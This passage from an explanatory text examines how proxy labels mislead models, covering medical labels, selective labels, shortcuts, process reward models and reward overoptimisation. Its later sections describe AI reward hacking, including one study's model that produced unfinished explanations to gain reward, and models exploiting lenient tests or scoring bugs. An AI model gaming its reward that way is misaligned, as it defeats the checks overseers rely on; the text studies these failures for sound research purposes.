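Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional improvement could come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients, but some could come from the networks recognising race.

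The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. If the network's score replaced the grade, and the same number of knees counted as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would double from 11% to 22%. The data do not show whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain. The researchers also could not determine which features of the knee the network had used.

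Reported pain comes from people, but it is not an annotation of the image. The patients described how their knees felt without interpreting an X-ray, so their answers could contain information that radiologists' readings lacked. Spending comes from precise billing records, yet it was the more misleading of the two labels. How objective a label looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will introduce or remove bias.

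### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Spending is known for every insured patient, but other outcomes are known only if someone makes a decision that reveals them. A hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders a test, and a court learns whether a defendant will reoffend on bail only if a judge releases them. These are called selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* gives the example of child welfare, where some outcomes are known only for the reports that officials chose to investigate.

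Suppose a hospital tests 200 of 1,000 patients, and a model is right about 180 of those 200. Its accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18%, if it is wrong about every untested patient, to 98%, if it is right about all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the recorded outcomes are consistent with both.

A model's accuracy on tested patients is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest, because doctors chose whom to test, often using information the model does not have. Imagine 500 patients with identical records. A doctor tests the 50 who look pale and unwell, and 20 of them have the disease. Of the 450 the doctor sends home untested, nine have it. A model trained on the tested patients will estimate the risk for such a record at 40%, when the true figure is 29 in 500, or 5.8%. The estimate would still look accurate on other patients the doctor chose in the same way, because about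 40% of them would have the disease.

Counting untested patients as healthy leads to a different mistake. The model would estimate the risk at 4%, and anyone who checked its answers would also count the nine missed cases as healthy. If doctors tend to overlook the disease in women, the model will learn that women are less likely to have it.

A new system is hard to evaluate when the data for judging it come from the same decisions it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). D'Amour's commentary discusses new statistical methods for estimating a system's performance under these conditions. The developers of these methods have tried them on real criminal justice decisions.

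### What natural experiments can recover

The simplest remedy is to test a random sample of the patients doctors would otherwise send home. This is reasonable when the test is cheap and safe, but releasing defendants at random would not be. Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, in which decision-makers are assigned to cases almost at random.

Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges by rota, so that both see a similar mix of defendants. Out of every 100, the lenient judge releases 90, and police later re-arrest 18 of them. The strict judge releases 80, and police re-arrest 14. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the ten extra releases account for the four extra re-arrests. The defendants whom only the lenient judge would release therefore have a re-arrest rate of about 40%, even though nobody can identify them individually.

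The same records can test a model. The researchers start with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, because they know what happened to all of them. They use the model to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk and calculate what would have happened if the judge had detained them. If seven of the ten were among the 18 whom police arrested again, 11 arrests remain among the other 80. The strict judge also released 80 people, and police arrested 14 of them again. The model would therefore have prevented three more arrests than the strict judge did, without jailing more people.

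Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in this way to study bail decisions in New York City. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, two of the researchers who examined the spending label, similarly used differences in how readily emergency departments tested patients for heart attacks. *Ground(less) Truth* lists a related method that depends on decision-makers accepting different shares of cases.

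This approach assumes that the judges' cases are comparable and that the lenient judge is more lenient towards every kind of defendant. If the strict judge is harsher on theft but more lenient on drug offences, the ten extra defendants are no longer a well-defined group. With only 100 cases per judge, a difference of four arrests could easily be due to chance, so real studies need many thousands of cases.

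Comparisons of this kind cannot show whether the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detains would have been arrested again if released. If the court had released all 100, the number arrested again could have been anywhere from 18 to 28. If a model recommends releasing some of those ten, its predictions about them cannot be checked against the data.

A natural experiment does not make re-arrest a good measure of crime either. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who commit the same offence may have different chances of arrest.

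### Shortcuts in heart ultrasound

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the target. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' age, sex and self-reported race using heart ultrasound videos from two hospital systems, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai.

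A network trained on Stanford's videos recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 on other Stanford patients and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford, depending on the group, and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained on the same view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai had an AUC for race of only 0.54 to 0.60.

Standard ultrasound measurements hardly differ between racial groups, so it was unclear what the networks had detected. They may have detected signs of illness. In the Cedars-Sinai records, 41% of the entries for Black patients listed chronic kidney disease, compared with 25% for white patients, and high blood pressure was also more common among Black patients. Many such conditions affect how the heart looks on a scan. A simple formula that received only the patients' diagnoses distinguished white patients from others with an AUC of 0.62.

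To find out how much a network could gain from such differences, Duffy and colleagues created training sets of equal size in which they controlled the mix of patients. In one, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. In the most extreme, all the white patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with patients above and below 65. Depending on the mix, the AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing the racial mix had little effect on the AUCs for sex and age, which stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

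In the most extreme version, "white" and "male" are the same label, so a network that recognises sex can predict race without learning anything else. Its AUC for race approaches its AUC for sex. This can only happen if the test patients have the same imbalance as the training patients. If half of each racial group in the test set were men, even a perfect detector of sex would have an AUC of 0.5 for race.

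With the 80% mix, a perfect sex detector would predict race correctly 80% of the time on data with the same mix and 50% of the time on balanced data. Developers usually take their test set from the same source as their training set, so the shortcut works equally well on both. To detect a suspected shortcut, they need test data in which it doesn't predict the label.

The experiment shows that a network can predict race almost entirely through another characteristic, but not how far the original networks did so. Balancing the sexes in the Cedars-Sinai training data reduced the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex cannot explain much of that result. Duffy and colleagues think that differences between the groups could account for most of the networks' success. This is plausible given how well the diagnoses alone predicted race, but a formula that scores about as well as a network may not use the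 same information.

Networks have recognised race much more reliably in other types of image, including chest X-rays and mammograms. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports very high accuracy on single MRI images of the heart. Accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the images but fell when they cropped tightly around it. Fat under the skin and flaws in the images influenced the predictions most.

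As in the neuron experiment, removing part of an image can test what a network relies on. If a network that is supposed to assess the heart still works when the heart is removed from the image, it must be using something else.

Such signals matter when a network's real task is to diagnose disease. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes earlier research in which models reading chest X-rays wrongly classified Black female patients as healthy more often than white male patients. A shortage of examples from the affected groups did not fully explain the difference. A network that can recognise a patient's group could learn that one group has fewer recorded diagnoses, but these findings do not prove that this caused the difference.

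Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Age is a legitimate clue for EchoNext, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. Age would be a shortcut if researchers wanted to know whether the tracing itself shows a damaged valve.

### A checklist for measured labels

*Ground(less) Truth* identifies five sources of bias in recorded outcomes. Which ones apply depends on whether the decision the model informs can change the outcome. A biologist's opinion of a photograph has no effect on whether the neuron is dead, so the only bias that applies is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the label and the target. Joining a care programme can improve a patient's health and increase spending on doctor visits, so the other four apply as well.

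Intervention effects are the least obvious of these. Suppose a school wants to find pupils who will fail without tutoring. In the past, it tutored 100 struggling pupils, which reduced their failure rate from 60% to 20%. A model trained on the recorded results will estimate the risk for similar pupils at 20%, so the school may decide they do not need tutoring.

The table turns all five sources into questions and applies them to the spending software.

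| Source of bias | Question to ask | Answer for the spending software |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Does the label differ from the target in a way that follows a pattern? | Yes. Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses. |
| Intervention effects | Did earlier decisions change the outcome? | Probably not much overall, because only 1.3% of the records were for people in the programme. |
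| Selective labels | Whose outcome is missing? | Spending is known for everyone, but nobody knows how patients in the programme would have done without it. |
| Selection bias | Did earlier decisions favour some kinds of people, so that the records represent others poorly? | Yes, for anyone studying the programme's effects. Its patients had mostly been expensive before. |
| Confounding | Did something outside the records affect both the decision and the outcome? | Probably. Doctors may have chosen patients using what they knew about their home life or motivation. |

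The last three answers matter most for the health system's real aim, which is to predict who would benefit from the programme. The software's developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. This may be wrong if some people are too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. Comparing patients inside and outside the programme would not show whether the assumption is right, because doctors did not choose patients at random.

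Shortcuts need a separate check because they can arise even when every label is correct. The developers of the spending software could look for inputs that predict spending without being signs of illness. To test a suspect input, such as the previous year's costs, they could remove it, retrain the model and see whether its scores match patients' health more closely.

How people respond to the model is also worth checking. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes this question and gives an example in which judges read descriptions of imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk estimate reduced the chance of a prison sentence for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but increased it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. Even an accurate model could have widened the gap between rich and poor in this case.

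The first row of the table is the hardest to address, because nobody can measure the target directly. *Ground(less) Truth* recommends testing a model against several other outcomes that experts consider related to the target, as the comparison of spending with chronic conditions and blood tests did. The method works only if the outcomes do not all share the same error. For example, agreement between total spending and hospital spending would be weak evidence, because a patient who cannot get to a hospital has less of both.

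The replacement label needs the same scrutiny, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study were sicker on average than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so more of their conditions may have gone unrecorded. If a tenth of Black patients' conditions were missing and none of white patients' were, the 4.8 conditions recorded for Black patients at the 97th percentile would really be about 5.3. The software's bias would then be worse than the researchers calculated, and a model trained on diagnosed conditions would still underestimate how ill Black patients were. A health system could estimate how many conditions go undiagnosed by offering the same tests to a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely see a doctor.

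## Automatic labels for language models: answers, steps and later outcomes

Most of what a language model writes can't be checked against a measurement. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a program can compare a solution's final answer with a known one or test whether code works. Developers train models on the result of this check, which they call a verifiable reward.

### Training on a program's verdict

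With verifiable rewards, the model writes its own training examples, whereas a photograph of a neuron exists before any network is trained on it. In the standard version, which *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes formally, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores each one. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

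Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. A right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write everything in the two successful attempts, including any steps that were wrong or did nothing. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

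Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, so it can learn methods that no annotator would have demonstrated. But the reward depends only on what the program checks.

| Check | What the program records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the last line matches the answer key | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs | Whether the output is as expected on those inputs | Whether the code works on other inputs, and whether it is secure |
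| Proof checker | Whether every step follows from the formal rules | Whether the formal statement says what someone wanted to prove |

*ProcessBench* (2024) collects 3,400 model-written solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH (school competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes on the same problems. But if the pattern holds, the final answer is a worse proxy for sound reasoning on harder problems, where people also find the reasoning hardest to check.

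A strict checker does not guarantee that a model learns a general skill either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in tool that checks whether code meets its specification. The average reward reached 0.752 on training problems, but on held-out problems it peaked at 0.581 and then fell to 0.539 while the training reward was still rising. This suggests the model had started to overfit the training problems.

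### People marking every step

A single label for a 20-step solution does not show which step went wrong, so researchers also train process reward models, which score each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, trained one on human annotations. Its dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful.

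When choosing solutions, the researchers preferred ones with a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of their reward model, because each of these had to contain at least one mistake that the model had missed.

For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was right. They then generated many solutions to each test problem with a language model and used each reward model to select one. The process reward model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, more than the outcome model. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

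Here human annotations produced a better model than an automatic label. The two training sets differed in size and content, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the annotators. This let them label the same solutions in three ways: step by step with the large model, as a whole with the large model, and as a whole by checking the final answer.

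Step marks worked best. The large model's overall verdict also worked noticeably better than the answer check, though both gave one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues explain that the answer check marks a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The check is much less reliable for judging the solution than for judging the answer, so it has the same kind of flaw as the spending label for illness.

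### Labelling a step by sampling

Paying people to read 800,000 steps is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with a language model called a completer. To label a step, the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and finishes the solution *k* times. A program counts how many of these continuations reach the known answer:

soft label = successful continuations ÷ *k*

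hard label = 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, but no person has to judge anything.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the label can be wrong. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. If the squares are *x*² and *y*², then (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) = 133. The next step in the solution incorrectly factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130.

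A weak completer continues from the wrong step and gets a fraction. A stronger one calculates that *x* would be 11.5, tries other factors and finds 19 × 7. This gives *x* = 13 and *y* = 6, and the right answer, 169 + 36 = 205. If three of eight continuations recover this way, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a flawless step.

The opposite error happens when a step is correct but the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. All eight continuations fail, and the correct step gets a label of 0. The label measures how likely this completer is to reach the right answer from that step, which is only a proxy for whether the step is correct.

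Taking more samples does not solve the problem. If the completer repairs a wrong step in 10% of continuations, the step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations, 57% with eight and almost 100% with 64. More samples do make correct steps on hard problems less likely to get a 0 by chance. But if the completer succeeds 10% of the time from both a correct step and a wrong one, no number of continuations can tell the two steps apart. *Math-Shepherd* reports that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more.

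Even so, *Math-Shepherd* claims that its labels produced a better reward model than the human labels in PRM800K did. The comparison was not entirely fair, because PRM800K's annotators had marked solutions from a version of GPT-4. A reward model trained on their labels may therefore have been less accurate on solutions from other models.

### Human labels against sampled ones

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team came to a different conclusion in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained reward models on sampled labels, on labels from a large language model that judged each step, and on PRM800K, then tested each reward model in two ways.

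In the ProcessBench test, the model had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero. In the other test, the model chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and only the final answer counted.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when choosing among eight |
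|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels was clearly best for finding errors, although those labels covered the fewest solutions and only MATH problems. The gap was largest on difficult problems. On the hardest set, F1 was 44.3 with human labels and 19.8 with the team's sampled labels.

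Some of this lead may come from the choice of solutions rather than from the labels. Lightman and colleagues deliberately collected convincing mistakes, and they estimated in a simulation that such selection makes each label worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. ProcessBench's answer key also consists of human annotations, which might favour a model trained on human labels, although people should disagree less about a line of algebra than about a blurred neuron. Sampling also did worse than the language model's judgement, and that comparison is cleaner because both used the same 860,000 solutions.

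The last three rows reverse order when the models choose among eight solutions. The differences are small, and none of the four models did better than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. But the reversal makes sense, because overlooking mistakes can raise a model's score on this test.

Suppose one solution contains a wrong step that a later step cancels out, so its final answer is right. Another is correct until a mistake in the last line makes its answer wrong. A strict judge of steps gives both a low score and may choose the second. A model trained on sampled labels tends to score the first solution highly, because continuations from similar wrong steps often reached the right answer. It gives the last line of the second a low score, because no later step can correct it. It therefore chooses the first solution, which is marked correct because its final answer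 is right.

Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence of this in solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on PRM800K. Several publicly available process reward models had largely become checkers of the final answer, and gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

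How step scores should be combined depends on what they estimate. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the steps, which is reasonable if each score is the chance that one step is correct. A sampled label already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Five steps each scored 0.5 would give about 0.03, even though the estimated chance of success is still one half. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on sampled labels chose better solutions when they used only the last step's score.

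Sampled labels can therefore be good enough when only the final answer matters, but they are a poor basis for judging whether the reasoning is sound. This also helps reconcile Math-Shepherd's claim with the later results, because the claim rested on choosing solutions with the right final answer.

### Correcting the sampled labels

Since the comparison, researchers have tried to model the errors in sampled labels instead of only collecting more labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, target wrong steps that the completer repairs. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step, and if it did, the continuation counts as a failure. In the example with 133, all three successes would become failures, so the wrong step would get a label of 0.

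This correction raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then used the reward model's scores to revise its training labels wherever the two differed strongly, and retrained the model, which raised the F1 score to 57.4. Such self-correction cannot remove systematic errors that the model has already learned.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, correct the labels on problems that are too hard for the completer. They divide each step's soft label by the completer's success rate from the beginning of the problem, and cap the result at 1. If the completer succeeds 40% of the time from the beginning and still 40% of the time after a certain step, that step gets a label of 1 instead of 0.4. If success falls to 10% after the next step, that step gets 0.25. They apply this correction only near the point where all continuations start to fail, because they found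 that the labels there often place the error a step or two late. Combined with selecting problems that the completer usually solves, the correction raised the F1 score from 19.9 to 59.1.

Wang and colleagues instead use a weak and a strong completer and keep only the labels on which both agree. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate, the strong one's 83.4%, and the labels they agreed on 94.1%. About 5,000 solutions labelled this way were enough to train a good reward model. As with the ambiguous neurons, though, the filter probably removes the hard steps.

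Zhang and colleagues also filter by agreement, keeping solutions where the sampled labels match a language model's judgement. A reward model trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions had an F1 score of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Models trained on automatic labels can therefore find errors better than those trained on PRM800K, at least with several times as many solutions. But much of the information in the filtered labels came from the judging model rather than from measurement. In the same test, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 by checking each solution for mistakes, without any special training.

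Other researchers focus on the uncertainty of estimates from only a few samples. If three of eight continuations succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as three successes in eight tries, instead of training the model to match an exact probability of 0.375.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled correct after very few successful completions often behave like mislabelled wrong steps, because the completer succeeded by accident or by correcting itself. Yet Zhang and colleagues got their best results by labelling a step correct if even one of eight completions succeeded, and every stricter threshold did worse. Both findings can hold if these steps are a mixture of repaired mistakes and correct steps on hard problems.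 In that case, labelling them all wrong would be as harmful as labelling them all correct, and it may be better to leave them out.

#### Methods that do not sample

Sampling is also slow, so some methods work from final answers alone. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict from an unfinished solution whether the final answer would be right. They marked a step as wrong if the predicted probability fell sharply at that step, for example from 0.8 to 0.3. This caught about 90% of simple calculation errors, where the two sides of an equals sign do not match. Those are among the easiest errors to detect, and the method still estimates whether the final answer will be right, not whether the step itself is correct.

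*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns step scores from outcomes, assuming that a solution is right only if all its steps are right. To test cases where this is false, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". Performance tended to fall as the share of flawed solutions rose, though they describe the method as robust. ProcessBench found a share much higher than 20% on olympiad problems, so the test does not cover the hardest cases.

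A more direct approach is to measure whether the step itself is valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) does this with Z3 and Isabelle, two programs that check formal logic and proofs. They label each step by whether it follows from the rules, so the label doesn't depend on the completer's ability or a lucky recovery. This works only for solutions in a formal language, but models write most of their mathematical reasoning in ordinary prose, so a reward model trained on formal steps has to transfer what it learned to prose.

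*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for checking each step with a programmed rule during training, without a learned reward model. Some outputs can fool a learned model but not a programmed rule, though the rule covers only what its author thought to specify.

The most recent results do not settle whether human annotators are still needed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors, and reports very low scores for a model trained on automatically generated labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (October 2026) uses sampled labels for a different task, writing tests that reveal bugs in code. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and agreed with 404 (about 90%). They may have been more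 inclined to agree because they were correcting existing labels rather than judging each step afresh.

### Learning from experiments that people have already run

Some labels for language models become available much later, after an experiment or event. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers and labelled each pair with the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The input described the two ideas and the goal but included no results.

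They trained GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and a search tool supplied only earlier related papers. The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without this training. Training it to write out its reasoning before each prediction gave about 48%.

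For the comparison with people, 25 researchers predicted the results of 45 pairs in their own areas of language research. Five of them judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each area, chosen after the fact | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 64.4% |

These percentages correspond to 22, 27 and 29 pairs. With so few pairs, chance could easily shift the system's score by 14 points either way, so the test is only weak evidence that the system beats the best experts. The test is stronger evidence that the experts had little idea which method would win. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, only about six points more than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins.

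The labels are also biased by what gets published. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model could do well by recognising which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system more likely to pick them. The system was 63.6% accurate on 35 ideas, some of them generated by AI, that researchers had tried out in unpublished projects. This test was small, but it is closer to how a laboratory would use the system, and the lower score suggests that accuracy in practice would be below 77%.

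Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the idea with a much smaller model and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Before training, the model was right at most 30% of the time. Afterwards it reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that had no training on this task. A version that explained its reasoning first, trained partly with a verifiable reward for the right prediction, reached 71.35%. (Their first attempt, which used the reward alone, led to reward hacking and unfinished explanations.)

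Labels from leaderboards are easier to collect but less reliable in one respect. Wen and colleagues compared methods only within a single paper, because two papers may use different settings or prepare the data differently. A leaderboard mixes results from many papers, so a method may rank first because of a larger model or more careful tuning. A model trained on these labels can learn to predict which method will rank first without learning which idea is better.

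Questions about world events provide labels in the same way. A question such as "Will the central bank raise interest rates by June?" has a recorded answer in July. Mule and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were nearly as accurate as human crowds on such questions. The label is noisy even if the record is perfect. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even an ideal forecaster who predicts it will be wrong 30% of the time.

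Developers can still train a model to give accurate probabilities by using a suitable penalty, such as the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome (1 or 0). If an event has a true chance of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance, although nobody observes that chance directly.

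### When the checker is wrong

Answer keys and unit tests contain errors too. If these errors are random and not too common, training still favours correct attempts, just as random label errors don't change a model's ranking of neurons.

If the answer key is wrong, every correct attempt at that problem is marked wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the effect of such errors by corrupting the reward labels. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did almost as well as with correct labels. The Qwen model tolerated up to 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science problems, but at 50% both it and a Llama model did worse on problems about graphs (networks of points and links). On mathematics, the Llama model earned nearly the same training reward however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

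*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* offers a reason models can tolerate so many wrong labels. Training reinforces a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If the answer key gives 7,413 when the correct answer is 12, probably none of the model's eight attempts will give 7,413, so they all earn zero and the problem is simply wasted. But if the key contains a mistake the model also makes, such as a sign error, training rewards the attempts that make it. A few plausible errors in a key could therefore do more harm than many absurd ones.

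Tests for code can also fail systematically. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

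The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only code that matches some detail of the original fix, a model that remembers the fix will pass, while one that solves the problem differently will fail. The audit also covered only problems that models often failed, which is where overly strict tests show up. Overly lenient tests would mostly be among the problems that models pass, so 16% is a minimum for overly strict tests and is little help in estimating how many are too lenient. For training, lenient tests are the greater danger, because they reward the model for code that does not work.

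## What changes when a model is trained to raise the measurement

A language model in training produces the outputs that the reward model or test program scores, whereas a network that classifies neurons cannot alter the calcium sensor. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, even when the high score comes from a mistake in the scoring.

A proxy can be good enough to label data for a classifier and still fail as a reward. Classifier labels have to be right about the cases that people normally collect, and random errors mostly average out. When the proxy is used as a reward, it has to be right about the highest-scoring outputs, where errors in the model's favour are concentrated. A test suite that passes one faulty program in a thousand would be almost harmless for labelling existing code, but using it as a reward could teach a model to write faulty programs that pass.

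### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. Researchers also used this method to test process reward models.

Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error, with the true value and the error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This score is a reasonable proxy by ordinary standards, since it ranks the better of two random answers higher 75% of the time.

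Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for how much of a high score is real. When both averages are zero, it is:

expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

True value and error both have a variance of 1 here, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 4.6, and the true value behind it averages half of that, or 2.3. Choosing by true value instead would give an average of about 3.24.

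| Number of answers | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's score still averages twice its true value. With errors of this kind, more optimisation always raises the true value, but by less than it raises the score. Noisier scores widen the gap. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 1,000 would have an average score of 7.2 and an average true value of only 1.4.

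### When errors have heavier tails than true values

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a common example.

As a rough example, suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 20 points regardless of the answer's quality. A pool of 100 answers usually contains no such answer, and the true value of the highest-scoring answer averages about 1.6. A pool of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and it always wins. The average true value is then about 1.0, lower than with 100 answers. Checking the score on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the problem, because the bug affects only about one pair in 500.

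In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about selecting answers by scores that contain errors. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than they do, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the average true value back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, the average true value can grow without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

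Developers usually try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the original model's, averaged over the new model's answers. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers from the original model corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9.

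The penalty does not help when the errors have heavy tails. Suppose there is an answer with a score of 1,000 that the original model gives once in a million attempts. If the new model gives it once in a hundred attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence, with no improvement in true value.

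They also examined two publicly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for unusual text with very high scores found only modest ones, in text that the language model would almost never write. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) later estimated the tails of reward scores for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-n can keep improving even when the scores have a heavy tail, if correct answers account for most of the extreme scores.

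Even if the errors have light tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving the true value when the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average. With enough candidates, almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The true value of the top-scoring answer then cannot rise much above 1, however many answers the model writes. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

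### How quality rises and then falls

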